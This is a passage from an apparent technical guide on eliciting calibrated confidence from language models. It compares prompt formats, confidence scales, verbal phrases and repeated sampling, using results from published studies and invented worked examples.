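*Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (2021) compares several more refined ECE estimators and advises against using any of them on very small samples. Above about 300 samples, many of them perform alike. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives an interval for a squared version of ECE that allows for the bias, though its guarantees hold only as the sample grows large. A company with just 100 labelled questions would do better to rely on signed overconfidence and the Brier score, which need no bins and do not have ECE's upward bias. Using the same questions for every prompt or model it compares would also let it detect smaller improvements, because differences in difficulty would affect them all equally.

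## Wording the request for a confidence

A company that finds GPT-4o overconfident by 19 points can't retrain the model, but it can change how it asks for the confidence. It might ask for several guesses, have the model judge its answer in a new chat, or warn the model that its past confidences were too high. Some of these changes have cut calibration error by half or more. Fewer have made the stated confidence more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, and a few have made it less useful.

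### Six formats

Most of the prompts that researchers have tested follow one of six formats, shortened here:

| Format | What the user asks | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Give your best guess and the probability that it is correct. | 1 |
| Second turn | Give your best guess. *Then, in the same chat:* How likely is your guess to be correct? | 2 |
| Several guesses | Give your four best guesses and a probability for each. | 1 |
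| Reasoning first | Work through the problem, then give your answer and your confidence. | 1 |
| Step confidences | Split the problem into steps and give your confidence in each. *The user multiplies them.* | 1 |
| Fresh chat | *In a new chat:* Here are a question and a possible answer. How likely is the answer to be correct? | 2 |

Small changes of wording within a format seem to matter less than the choice of format. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 100 questions twice, once asking them to rate their confidence between 0 and 1 and once asking them to accompany the answer with a confidence score in the same range. The two sets of confidences correlated at 0.84 to 0.88, but the correlations would be just as high if one wording had raised every number by 0.1. A company should therefore keep the exact wording fixed when it compares confidences across models or dates.

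### Several guesses

Tian and colleagues ran the first broad comparison of these formats on commercial chat models. They used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 from SciQ (science exam questions) and all 817 from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Their baseline was agreement among ten samples. The table shows their results for GPT-4 and for Llama-2-70B-Chat, an open-weight model. AUC is their measure of selective answering, not AUROC.

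| Model and questions | ECE: sampled | ECE: one guess | ECE: four guesses | AUC: sampled | AUC: one guess | AUC: four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 | 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.959 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 | 0.820 | 0.843 | 0.815 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 | 0.462 | 0.622 | 0.619 |
| Llama-2-70B, TriviaQA | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.069 | 0.865 | 0.793 | 0.816 |
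| Llama-2-70B, SciQ | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 | 0.707 | 0.648 | 0.648 |
| Llama-2-70B, TruthfulQA | 0.405 | 0.386 | 0.231 | 0.407 | 0.502 | 0.465 |

On SciQ, asking GPT-4 for a probability barely improved on sampling, but asking for four guesses cut the calibration error by about three-quarters. AUC hardly changed, so the four-guess prompt did not make GPT-4's stated probabilities much more useful for deciding which answers to trust.

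Tian and colleagues based the request for several candidate answers on a finding from psychology that people become less overconfident after considering why they might be wrong. The request also leaves less probability for any one answer. A model that gives only "Michio Sugeno" can assign it 95% without contradiction, but if it must also name three other candidates and give each a probability, it has less left for Sugeno. Michael and colleagues used the same approach on multiple-choice questions, asking GPT-4o and ten other models to state a likelihood for every option.

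The method helped Llama-2-70B less. Its stated confidences had lower calibration error than sampling on all three sets, but its AUC fell on TriviaQA and SciQ, so sampling would have been better there for choosing which questions were safest to answer. The method helped Claude 1 even less. On SciQ, its calibration error rose from 0.216 with sampling to 0.265 with one stated guess.

The advantage of four guesses also shrinks if the user can correct the confidences afterwards. Tian and colleagues rescaled each set of confidences with a single parameter fitted on labelled questions. GPT-4's Brier score on SciQ was then better with one guess (0.165) than with four (0.185), and one guess also did better on TruthfulQA. Asking for more guesses had mainly corrected the overall level of the confidences, and a company with labelled examples can make that correction itself.

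Later work partly confirms that stated confidence can beat sampling. In *Calibrating the Confidence of Large Language Models by Eliciting Fidelity*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared the two on GPT-4-Turbo with four multiple-choice question sets. Stated confidence had the lower calibration error on three of them, including MMLU (0.045 against 0.153). They also tried a more elaborate method. After the model chose an option, they replaced that option's text with "All other options are wrong" and asked again to see whether the model would stick with its choice. They then combined the result with the spread of ten sampled answers. This improved GPT-3.5's calibration on three of the four sets, but for GPT-4-Turbo, plain stated confidence was better calibrated than the combined method on three of the four and took much less computation.

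### Reasoning before the number

Asking a model to reason first can lower its calibration error by raising its accuracy, even if its stated confidence changes little. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compared five prompt formats on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using questions on arithmetic, dates, common sense, law and business ethics. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reasoning first raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 28% to 80.3%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.66 to 0.10, but its AUROC, which measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, also fell, from 0.65 to 0.55. The model already stated high confidence without reasoning first, so its ECE fell because more of its answers were correct.

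The effect is clearer with GPT-4. With reasoning first, it answered 93.6% of the GSM8K problems correctly and gave every answer a confidence of 100%. This produced a low ECE of 0.064, but the confidences could not be used to tell wrong answers from right ones. Where reasoning did not raise accuracy, calibration did not improve. On business ethics, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 67% to 61% with reasoning, and its ECE rose from 0.23 to 0.30.

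Tian and colleagues had already found that reasoning first did not noticeably improve calibration on factual questions, where there is little to work out. Reasoning is still worth requesting on multi-step problems because more right answers are valuable in themselves. The lower ECE does not show that the confidences have become more informative.

The step-by-step format tries to get more from the reasoning by asking for a confidence in each step and multiplying:

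C = C₁ × C₂ × … × C_n

Multiplying the confidences of five steps at 95% gives an overall confidence of 77%, and ten steps give 60%. The product is accurate only if each figure is the chance that a step is correct given that the earlier ones were, and if any wrong step makes the final answer wrong. The same solution also gets a lower overall confidence when written in ten steps than in five, unless the model raises its confidence in each step enough to compensate.

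Compared with simply asking GPT-3.5 to reason first, multiplying its confidence in each step raised its average AUROC over the five datasets from 0.55 to 0.60 but left its average ECE at about 0.24. Much of the AUROC gain came from the date questions, where AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.72. On the law questions, it stayed at 0.49, no better than chance.

No format was best in every case. Asking for several guesses did best overall on GPT-3.5, with an ECE of 0.17 on law, but this format leaves out the reasoning, and GPT-3.5 solved only 22.8% of the GSM8K problems when using it. On GPT-4, the most consistent gains came from asking the model to judge the answer in a new chat.

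### Judging the answer afterwards

Tian and colleagues got worse results when they asked for the confidence in a follow-up question than when they asked for the answer and confidence together. For a single guess from GPT-3.5, moving the confidence to a second turn raised the calibration error from 0.068 to 0.131 on TriviaQA and from 0.234 to 0.340 on SciQ. AUC on SciQ fell from 0.744 to 0.677.

One possible cause is that models are more confident in an answer when the chat shows it as their own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested this by placing the same answer either in the model's part of the chat or in the user's message. They tested all four options of each MMLU question, including ones the model would not have chosen. Averaged over six open-weight models, stated confidence was 18 points higher for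 answers presented as the model's own, and ECE was 0.18 higher. With GPT-5.2, the differences were 11 points and 0.087.

In the same experiment, the model's separate judgements of the four options were inconsistent with one another. Only one option can be right, so the confidences for a question should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers asked, the average total was between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own. Presenting them as the user's reduced it to between 135% and 243%.

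The evidence favours pasting the answer into a new chat as a "possible answer" over asking "are you sure?" in the old one. It is stronger for how high the stated confidence is than for how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not report AUROC, and the improvement in GPT-5.2's Brier score for stated percentages was not statistically significant.

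Asking a model to judge its answer in a second pass can also make its confidence less informative. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, Gemini 2.5 Flash's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.812, far above the other models tested. When the model instead judged in a second pass whether its answer was true, its AUROC fell to 0.507, although the same procedure improved discrimination for the other models. A company should test a second pass on its own model before paying for twice as many calls.

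### A warning and a debate

Hsiao tested two additions to an ordinary request for confidence. The first is a warning that the model has been consistently overconfident in past evaluations, especially when it answers "False", and should look for reasons it might be wrong before giving a high number. The second is a "self-debate", in which the model argues for True, argues for False and then decides, all in one reply.

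The main test used judging tasks, in which a model reads a source document and decides whether it supports a claim. Hsiao took 300 examples from each of nine tasks and ran ten closed models on all 2,700. The plain prompt already asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 and explained what each range meant. The calibration error is a version of ECE with equal numbers of answers in each bin. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on unsupported claims, so a model cannot do well by always giving the more common verdict. The table shows the results for seven of the models.

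| Model | Error: plain | Error: warning | Error: warning and debate | Error: debate only | Balanced accuracy: plain | Balanced accuracy: warning and debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 4.8% | 4.1% | 10.9% | 81.3% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.2% | 4.0% | 4.4% | 11.0% | 81.7% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.8% | 7.6% | 10.6% | 82.4% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7% | 7.1% | 9.1% | 11.6% | 81.3% | 81.9% |
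| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.1% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 7.9% | 80.9% | 82.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2% | 7.5% | 8.1% | 10.2% | 81.5% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1% | 11.9% | 11.2% | 15.3% | 83.3% | 83.0% |

With both additions, GPT-4o's calibration error fell by about half. Its balanced accuracy fell by 1.1 points, which was not statistically significant on its own. The average changes in balanced accuracy were a loss of 1.8 points for the five older models, including GPT-4o, o1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a gain of 0.7 points for the five newer ones, although Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell slightly.

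In Hsiao's ablation, which adds and removes the parts separately, the improvement in calibration came from the warning. The warning alone reduced the error significantly in all ten models, by an average of 4.5 points in the older group and 3.6 in the newer one. The debate alone left the average error almost unchanged, though GPT-4o's rose from 8.0% to 10.9%. In GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, adding the debate to the warning reduced the improvement by about two points.

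The debate did affect how much of the scale the models used. Hsiao measured this with a "spread" score, which reaches 100% when the probabilities are distributed evenly from 0 to 1. GPT-4o's score rose from 66.0% to 88.8% with both the warning and the debate. The warning caused most of the widening, but the debate added to it in six of the ten models. The debate also accounts for the newer models' gain in balanced accuracy, since the warning alone left their average unchanged.

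For GPT-4o, a cheaper compromise would be to keep the warning and let the model reason freely instead of debating. This gave an error of 5.1% and a balanced accuracy of 81.6%, slightly above the plain prompt's. With free reasoning, GPT-5.4 had an error of 8.4% and a balanced accuracy of 81.8%, much the same as with the debate.

Hsiao also had models rate the quality of summaries and chatbot replies, a more subjective task. With the warning and debate, the scores' agreement with human ratings depended less on how much the raters disagreed with each other. On the summaries, the stated confidence of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 held up better on subjective criteria than a score computed from token probabilities. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the token-probability score held up better.

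To check the main result, Hsiao ran six of the models on a second sample of 300 examples per task, with almost no overlap with the first. Every significant change in calibration error, spread and balanced accuracy remained significant. This rules out a lucky sample, but the tasks and prompts were the same, so it doesn't show that the warning works on trivia or customer enquiries.

Outside judging tasks, the nearest evidence for asking a model to consider both sides comes from forecasting. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested several prompts for the probability of future events, and a "bi-direction" prompt improved calibration over the default in four of five models. According to the paper, this suggests that models lean too far towards Yes. But the choice of model mattered more than the prompt, since GPT-5 was the best calibrated with every prompt and Llama 4 Scout the worst.

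### Does a warning only lower the numbers?

A warning might only make a model lower every confidence it states. If the model was overconfident, this would improve its calibration without giving the user any new information. The invented test of 100 answers shows how hard this effect is to detect from calibration scores.

Suppose a warning lowers all of GPT-4o's confidences by 19 points, so that 95%, 90% and 60% become 76%, 71% and 41%. Now suppose instead that it affects only 20 of the 60 answers at 95%, lowering their confidence to 70%, and that half of those 20 are wrong. The warning doesn't change the answers in either case.

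| Effect of the warning | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.235 | 0.64 |
| All confidences fall by 19 points | 0.07 | 0.198 | 0.64 |
| 20 answers fall from 95% to 70% | 0.14 | 0.202 | 0.75 |

The selective drop is more useful, although the uniform drop has the better ECE and a slightly better Brier score. The uniform drop leaves AUROC unchanged, and the company could have achieved it by subtracting 19 points itself. After the selective drop, the 40 answers still at 95% contain two errors, down from 12 in the original group. Correcting the remaining levels on labelled examples could lower the Brier score to 0.166, compared with 0.193 for the uniform drop.

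Hsiao's results don't show which of these happened, since the metrics don't include AUROC. The full prompt had a better Brier score in 67 of 90 combinations of model and task, and 38 of those improvements were statistically significant, but a uniform drop would improve the Brier score too. The wider spread is stronger evidence against a uniform drop, because subtracting the same amount from every confidence would move the clusters without spreading them out. But the confidences could have spread out at random, without the lower ones going to the wrong answers.

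The extra warning about "False" verdicts can change how the answers rank by confidence, by lowering confidence in one kind of verdict more than the other. If a model is overconfident in its "False" verdicts, the warning adds information, but that information comes from whoever wrote the prompt. A company that copies the warning without checking its own results may be telling its model something untrue.

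Other experiments have had mixed results. *SteerConf* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested a prompt that told GPT-3.5 to be very cautious and to give low confidence on almost all answers. With the ordinary prompt, the model had stated 100% confidence on a set of counting problems and been right about half the time. With the cautious prompt, about 90% of the answers it gave with 100% confidence were right, as were about 10% of those it gave with 10% confidence. The instruction therefore did more than lower every stated confidence by the same amount.

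In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a prompt meant to suppress phrases associated with overconfidence cut the ECE of a Llama-based reasoning model from 0.245 to 0.079, but the model's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 25.1%. Its AUROC also fell from 0.691 to 0.528, leaving its confidence nearly useless for spotting errors. Judging the prompt by ECE alone would miss both declines.

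Vague appeals to caution do little. When Xiong and colleagues began a prompt with "You are a cautious GPT", GPT-3.5's ECE was 0.281, compared with 0.274 for "You are a confident GPT". Zhou and colleagues tried a milder instruction, telling GPT-3.5 to avoid wrong answers with high confidence because the decisions were important. This lowered its mean confidence by less than two points on each of seven datasets. Only the explicit request for low numbers had a large effect, of 15 to 26 points.

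Two papers on models that answer questions about images, *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) and *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?* (2025), include prompts that threaten to punish the model for confident errors. The second also includes a follow-up prompt saying that the model's answer seems wrong. Neither approach gives the model any information about how often it errs.

*REHEARSE* (2025) replaces a fixed warning with the model's own record. The model first plays a game in which it states confidences and receives scores, and a short summary of its results then goes at the start of every later prompt. The game is played only once, and each question still needs only one call. The record can also show that a model is underconfident, whereas a fixed warning pushes confidence in only one direction. This matters on easy questions, where Michael and colleagues found that most models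 already stated too little confidence.

### Combining cautious and confident prompts

*SteerConf* does not rely on any one instruction to produce the right level. Zhou and colleagues put each question to the model five times, with prompts ranging from very cautious to very confident, and treat a confidence that barely moves as more trustworthy. They multiply the mean of the five confidences by the share of replies that give the most common answer and by a measure of how steady the confidences were:

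c = μ × agreement × 1 / (1 + σ/μ)

Here μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. Suppose the five prompts produce confidences of 60%, 80%, 90%, 90% and 95%, and four of the five answers are the same. The mean is 83%, the agreement is 0.8 and the steadiness factor is 0.87, so the final confidence is 58%. Because neither factor can exceed 1, the formula can only lower the mean, which suits a model that is usually overconfident.

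With reasoning first, the method cut GPT-4's average ECE over seven datasets from 0.107 to 0.072 and raised its average AUROC from 0.655 to 0.811. Lowering all the stated confidences equally could not raise AUROC that much. There were exceptions, such as business ethics, where GPT-4's ECE rose from 0.061 to 0.093.

Much of the gain in discrimination may come from asking five times. On GPT-3.5, a single prompt had an average AUROC of 0.564 over five datasets, five repeats of the same prompt reached 0.730, and *SteerConf*'s varied prompts reached 0.754. Varying the prompts added little to discrimination on that model, though it reduced ECE from 0.187 to 0.117. On Llama 3, it raised AUROC more, from 0.652 for repeats to 0.745.

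*SteerConf* also uses the final confidence to choose which of the five answers to return, and this lowered GPT-3.5's average accuracy from 64.9% to 61.4%. Returning the most common answer instead raised accuracy to 66.8% and kept most of the improvement in AUROC, which was then 0.721. A company would have little reason to use the original rule unless it valued a small gain in discrimination more than the lost accuracy.

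### Choosing a prompt

The choice of prompt depends first on whether the company has labelled questions. If it does, it can correct confidences that are uniformly too high, so it should compare prompts by AUROC and accuracy and give ECE little weight. A single request for an answer and a confidence is a sensible starting point because it is cheap and often retains as much information as the longer formats.

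Without labelled questions, the level of the raw confidence numbers matters more. For short factual questions, asking for four guesses has the best support, although the main evidence comes from models released in 2023. For checking a claim against a source, Hsiao's warning has been tested better, on models up to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the newer models, the debate may be worth adding for a small gain in accuracy, but it makes replies longer, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were better calibrated without it.

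For calculations and other multi-step problems, the company should ask for reasoning first to get more right answers, and use a separate method to find the remaining errors. It could judge each answer in a fresh chat or repeat the question. Repeating the question raised GPT-3.5's AUROC on GSM8K far more than any single-reply format did.

Sometimes the company needs a number before it has an answer, for example to decide whether to send a question to a cheap model or an expensive one. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) prompts GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to consider briefly how many steps a problem would take and what could go wrong, and then to state their chance of success without solving it. This number describes the question, so the company should not reuse it as the confidence in the answer the model later gives.

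If the company compares ten prompts on only 100 questions, AUROC is so uncertain that the best prompt may have scored highest largely by luck. The company should narrow the choice to two or three prompts and confirm the best one's score on questions it didn't use to select it.

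## Choosing the scale on which confidence is stated

Most prompts that ask a model for its confidence request a whole number from 0 to 100, which gives the model 101 values to choose from. In the company's invented test, GPT-4o used only three of them. In practice, models use more, but nearly all their replies fall on a few values.

Dai and Wang tested whether a different scale would help. They put 1,000 questions from MMLU, 1,319 from GSM8K and 817 from TruthfulQA to six main models, with the temperature at zero. After each answer the model rated its confidence as a whole number, and the prompt explained that the bottom of the scale meant no confidence at all and the top meant absolute certainty. The results on the standard 0 to 100 scale were as follows:

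| Model | Commonest value | Share of replies | Share of top three values | Distinct values | Accuracy at commonest value | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 21 | 85% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 17 | 79% | 78% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 28 | 79% | 76% |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 24 | 76% | 72% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 19 | 83% | 79% |
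| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 15 | 71% | 68% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of exactly 100 in more than two-thirds of its replies and was wrong in about a fifth of those. Its accuracy at 100 was only one percentage point above its overall accuracy, so users could learn almost nothing from a stated 100 about which answers were more likely to be right.

Stated confidence probably clusters on round numbers because a model writes a number as text, and round numbers are common in the text it learned from. Dai and Wang read the token probabilities at the point where two open-weight models state their confidence. Multiples of five make up a fifth of the 0 to 100 scale, but they held 92% of the probability among LLaMA-4-Maverick's top candidates and 94% among Qwen3-235B's. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because nobody varied the training text. *Speaking in Self-Assessing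 Tongues* (2026) also reports clustering on a scale from 0 to 1, where two open-weight models tested on machine translation could state any value but used only multiples of 0.1.

### Coarse thresholds and empty bins

Suppose the company wants to send GPT-4o's most confident answers straight to customers and have staff check the rest. Because the model stated only three confidence values, the company has three thresholds to choose from. A threshold of 95% releases 60 of the 100 answers, and 20% of those 60 are wrong. Lowering the threshold to 90% releases 90 answers, of which 27% are wrong, and lowering it to 60% releases all 100. No threshold releases 70 answers or brings the error rate below 20%.

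Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, counted the thresholds available in 25 combinations of model and dataset, all with two possible answers. Stated confidence gave between 1 and 13 thresholds. For GPT-4o mini on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it gave only two, although it ranked the cases well. Asking ten narrower questions about each case and combining the replies using a fitted formula gave 228 thresholds and ranked the cases about equally well, but took ten times as many calls. For some other models, the same method ranked cases much worse. Correcting the stated values using labelled examples adds no thresholds, because every answer stated at 95% moves to the same new value.

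Clustering also makes expected calibration error (ECE) unstable. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's replies spanned only about 12 points of the 0 to 100 scale, so most of ten equal-width bins were empty or nearly so. On MMLU, the same replies gave an ECE of 0.082 with ten equal-width bins, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers. GPT-5.2 hardly ever stated 30% confidence, so none of these figures shows whether it would be right 30% of the time when it did.

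### How much a 0 to 20 scale helps

Dai and Wang compared five scales of different fineness, adding Llama-3-8B as a seventh model. They mainly report the efficiency ratio, meta-d′ divided by d′. At a ratio of 1, a model's stated confidences would carry all the information that its task performance implies it has. GPT-5.2's ratio was 0.92 on the standard scale.

| Scale | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average of seven models |
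|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 0 to 20 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| 0 to 50 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The 0 to 20 scale did best for every model and the 0 to 5 scale did worst. Each step on the 0 to 20 scale equals five percentage points, so a model could already express the same values as multiples of five out of 100, but models use the values more evenly on the 0 to 20 scale. On MMLU, the entropy of GPT-5.2's confidences, a measure of how widely they spread, rose from 1.48 to 2.85 bits, equivalent to going from about three equally common values to about seven.

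For GPT-5.2, the gain is small in practice. Its meta-d′ rose from 1.84 to 1.92 (95% interval for the difference: 0.03 to 0.14). If a company set a confidence threshold that 80% of right answers pass, then under the normal-curve assumption behind meta-d′, 15.9% of wrong answers would also pass on the old scale and 14.0% on the new one. At GPT-5.2's accuracy of 81%, about 27 errors per 1,000 questions would pass instead of 30. LLaMA-4-Maverick's ratio rose more, from 0.82 to 0.89, but its meta-d′ also rose by only 0.08, and the rest of the increase in its ratio came from a lower d′.

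Most of GPT-5.2's apparent calibration gain on MMLU from using a 0 to 20 scale instead of a 0 to 100 scale came from the binning method. With equal-width bins, its ECE fell from 0.082 to 0.054. With equal numbers of answers in each bin, it fell only from 0.051 to 0.048.

There are also reasons to doubt the exact ranking of the scales. Dai and Wang rescaled every confidence to run from 0 to 1, then applied thresholds of 0.90 and 0.95 for high confidence. On the 0 to 5 and 0 to 10 scales, only the maximum exceeds 0.9, while on the 0 to 20 scale both 19 and 20 do. The coarse scales may have done badly partly because of where the thresholds fell. AUROC needs no threshold, but Dai and Wang report it only for the 0 to 100 scale.

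Some of those AUROC figures are incompatible with the other results, so at least one of the published numbers must be wrong. Gemini's overall accuracy and its accuracy at a stated confidence of 100 imply that about 65% of its wrong answers had the maximum confidence, so no right answer could rank above them. That limits its AUROC to about 0.57, or 0.64 on the most favourable of the three datasets, but the reported average is 0.79.

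The 0 to 20 scale kept its advantage when the temperature and prompt changed. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, the ratio was 0.03 higher than on the 0 to 100 scale at temperatures of 0, 0.3 and 1, and also when the prompt asked the model to act as a calibrated forecaster. Dai and Wang did not test GPT-4o, but switching costs nothing, so the 0 to 20 scale is worth trying on the company's own questions. A company that has already fitted a correction to percentages would need to refit it.

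### Raising the lower bound

Removing the lower part of the confidence scale can lower a model's efficiency, even though models rarely state a confidence below 50%. Dai and Wang raised the lower bound to 20, 40 and then 60, telling the model each time that the new minimum meant no confidence at all. A minimum of 20 made little difference. With a minimum of 60, GPT-5.2's efficiency fell from 0.92 to 0.69, Gemini's from 0.74 to 0.58 and Qwen3-30B's from 0.62 to 0.43.

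The models did not spread their replies over the shorter scale, from 60 to 100. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's replies covered about 3 points, down from about 12 on the 0 to 100 scale. The fixed cut-off may again explain part of the fall in efficiency, because 95 on the shorter scale rescales to 0.875, which no longer counts as high. But the narrower spread doesn't depend on the cut-off, and it leaves even fewer usable thresholds.

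Unusual ranges didn't eliminate the preference for round numbers either. On a scale from 0 to 73, 77% of GPT-5.2's replies were still multiples of five, compared with 94% on the standard scale, and its efficiency fell to 0.85. On a scale from 3 to 38, 8.6% of GPT-5.2's replies and 21.2% of Qwen3-30B's were clearly outside the permitted range. Stated confidence also clusters at high values on short scales. *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026) used a scale from 1 to 9, and confidences were rarely below 7, even on datasets where the models did poorly.

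### Numbers or phrases

A prompt can also ask for a phrase such as "likely" instead of a number. People often find phrases more natural, but software that applies a threshold needs a probability assigned to each phrase.

One source of values is a survey of how people understand the phrases. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined earlier psychological studies into a table of 115 phrases, with an average of 336 human ratings each. The alternative is to measure how often the model is right when it uses each phrase on labelled questions. Suppose that in the company's test GPT-4o had used three phrases in place of its three numbers:

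| Phrase | Answers | Right | Value from human ratings | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 60 | 48 | 92% | 80% |
| Very likely | 30 | 18 | 85% | 60% |
| Possible | 10 | 5 | 46% | 50% |

GPT-4o would be overconfident by 14 points with the human values and by none with the measured values, at least on these 100 questions. AUROC would be 0.64 either way, because both mappings put the phrases in the same order. When Tian and colleagues tried both mappings with GPT-4 on SciQ, using measured accuracy likewise cut the calibration error from 0.148 to 0.028 but barely changed AUC. But measured values need plenty of data. The 50% for "possible" comes from ten answers, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 76%.

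Surveys also disagree about what probability people mean by a given word. "Likely" is assigned 66% in Duan and colleagues' table and 80% in the human mapping that *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) uses. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%.

Models interpret probability words roughly as people do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign a probability to each of 11 expressions, and the models' average values followed the same order as people's. The largest disagreement was over "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. In another test, each model converted a number into a phrase and then, in a separate request, converted the phrase back into a number. GPT-4o's second number was within 7 points of the original on average, whereas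 always answering 50 would have given an average error of 25 points.

A model may know what a phrase means without using it for the right answers. When Duan and colleagues fitted values to GPT-4o's results on SciQ, "almost certain" came out at 68% and "very likely" at 36%, below "I think" at 71%. These values are rough, since "likely" came out at exactly zero, which is implausible as a long-run accuracy and suggests that some phrases had very little data. Even so, on GSM8K, replacing the human values with fitted ones raised GPT-4o's AUROC from 0.41, which is worse than chance, to about 0.6.

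The fitted values may also fail on a new kind of question. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, measured the accuracy behind each phrase for seven models on seven datasets, and then used those accuracies as confidences on new questions:

| | ECE: phrases, same dataset | ECE: phrases, other datasets | ECE: stated numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.6% | 11.8% | 7.6% |
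| GPT-4o mini | 7.7% | 17.2% | 12.8% |
| Average of seven models | 8.2% | 17.7% | 16.6% |

On the same dataset, phrases did better than numbers for every model except GPT-4o. This comparison favours phrases, because their values came from labelled examples while the numbers were uncorrected. On other datasets, phrases did worse than the uncorrected numbers for six of the seven models.

In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models on 11 datasets to see whether each model at least uses confidence phrases consistently by its own standard. They assigned each phrase the average share of resampled replies that did not contradict the sentence containing it, rather than its accuracy. For GPT-5, these values differed from the agreement on new questions by an average of 0.11 within a dataset and 0.26 across datasets.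 The values for different phrases were also close together, so "probably" and "I think" might indicate much the same level of agreement.

The order of the phrases seemed more stable, but for Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash this was mainly because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of any hedge as a phrase. When they removed it, the average correlation between rankings on different datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The dependable distinction for these models was mainly between hedging and not hedging, which gives a company only one threshold.

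Numbers are therefore the safer choice for software, especially with GPT-4o. If customers prefer words, the company can correct the number first and then have its own program convert it to a phrase from a fixed list, so that "likely" always means the same range.

### Checking a scale

A company can measure how badly stated confidences cluster by counting the replies at each value in its calibration test log. It needs the number of distinct values, the share of replies at the three most common values, and the accuracy at the most common one. In the invented test, GPT-4o used only three values, so those three covered all its replies. It stated 95% most often, on 60 answers, and 80% of those were right. With 60 answers, that accuracy is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole 15-point gap between confidence and accuracy.

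The company should compare the accuracy of answers at the most common confidence value with both that value and the model's overall accuracy. GPT-4o's accuracy was 9 points higher on answers given at 95% confidence than overall, so its stated confidence still gives some information about whether an answer is right. If the two accuracies are nearly equal, as with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and most replies state that value, correcting the numbers will not help much and the company will need another signal.

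To choose between a scale of 0 to 20 and one of 0 to 100, the company should ask the model the same questions on both scales and compare AUROC. If the difference is within the margin of error, it can keep the scale it already has. A larger number of distinct values does not by itself make a scale better. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (Yang, Tsai and Yamada, 2024) treats the number of distinct values and their variance as signs of how informative a model's confidences are, but adding random noise to every confidence would raise both.

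## Asking several times and measuring agreement

In the company's test, GPT-4o stated 95% confidence in 60 of its 100 answers. Rescaling the stated confidence cannot separate those answers, because they all have the same number, but asking each question several times may. GPT-4o will repeat a firm answer in most of its replies, whereas random sampling tends to produce different answers when it is guessing, even if it states 95% confidence in each one.

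Suppose the company asks GPT-4o each of those 60 questions four more times. All five answers match on 45 questions, and 41 of those 45 answers are right. The answers vary on the other 15 questions, and only 7 of the original answers to those are right. If the company releases only the 45 consistent answers, its error rate is 9%, compared with 20% when it released all 60 under its old threshold. Using agreement to rank the answers tied at 95% raises AUROC for the whole test from 0.64 to 0.71.

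Four errors remain because GPT-4o repeated them every time. A model can give a false fact it has learned as consistently as a true one, so its answers can all agree and still be wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all mean the same as the wrong answer the model gives with randomness switched off. Taking more samples would be unlikely to expose such an error.

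### From replies to a score

The procedure has three steps and an optional fourth:

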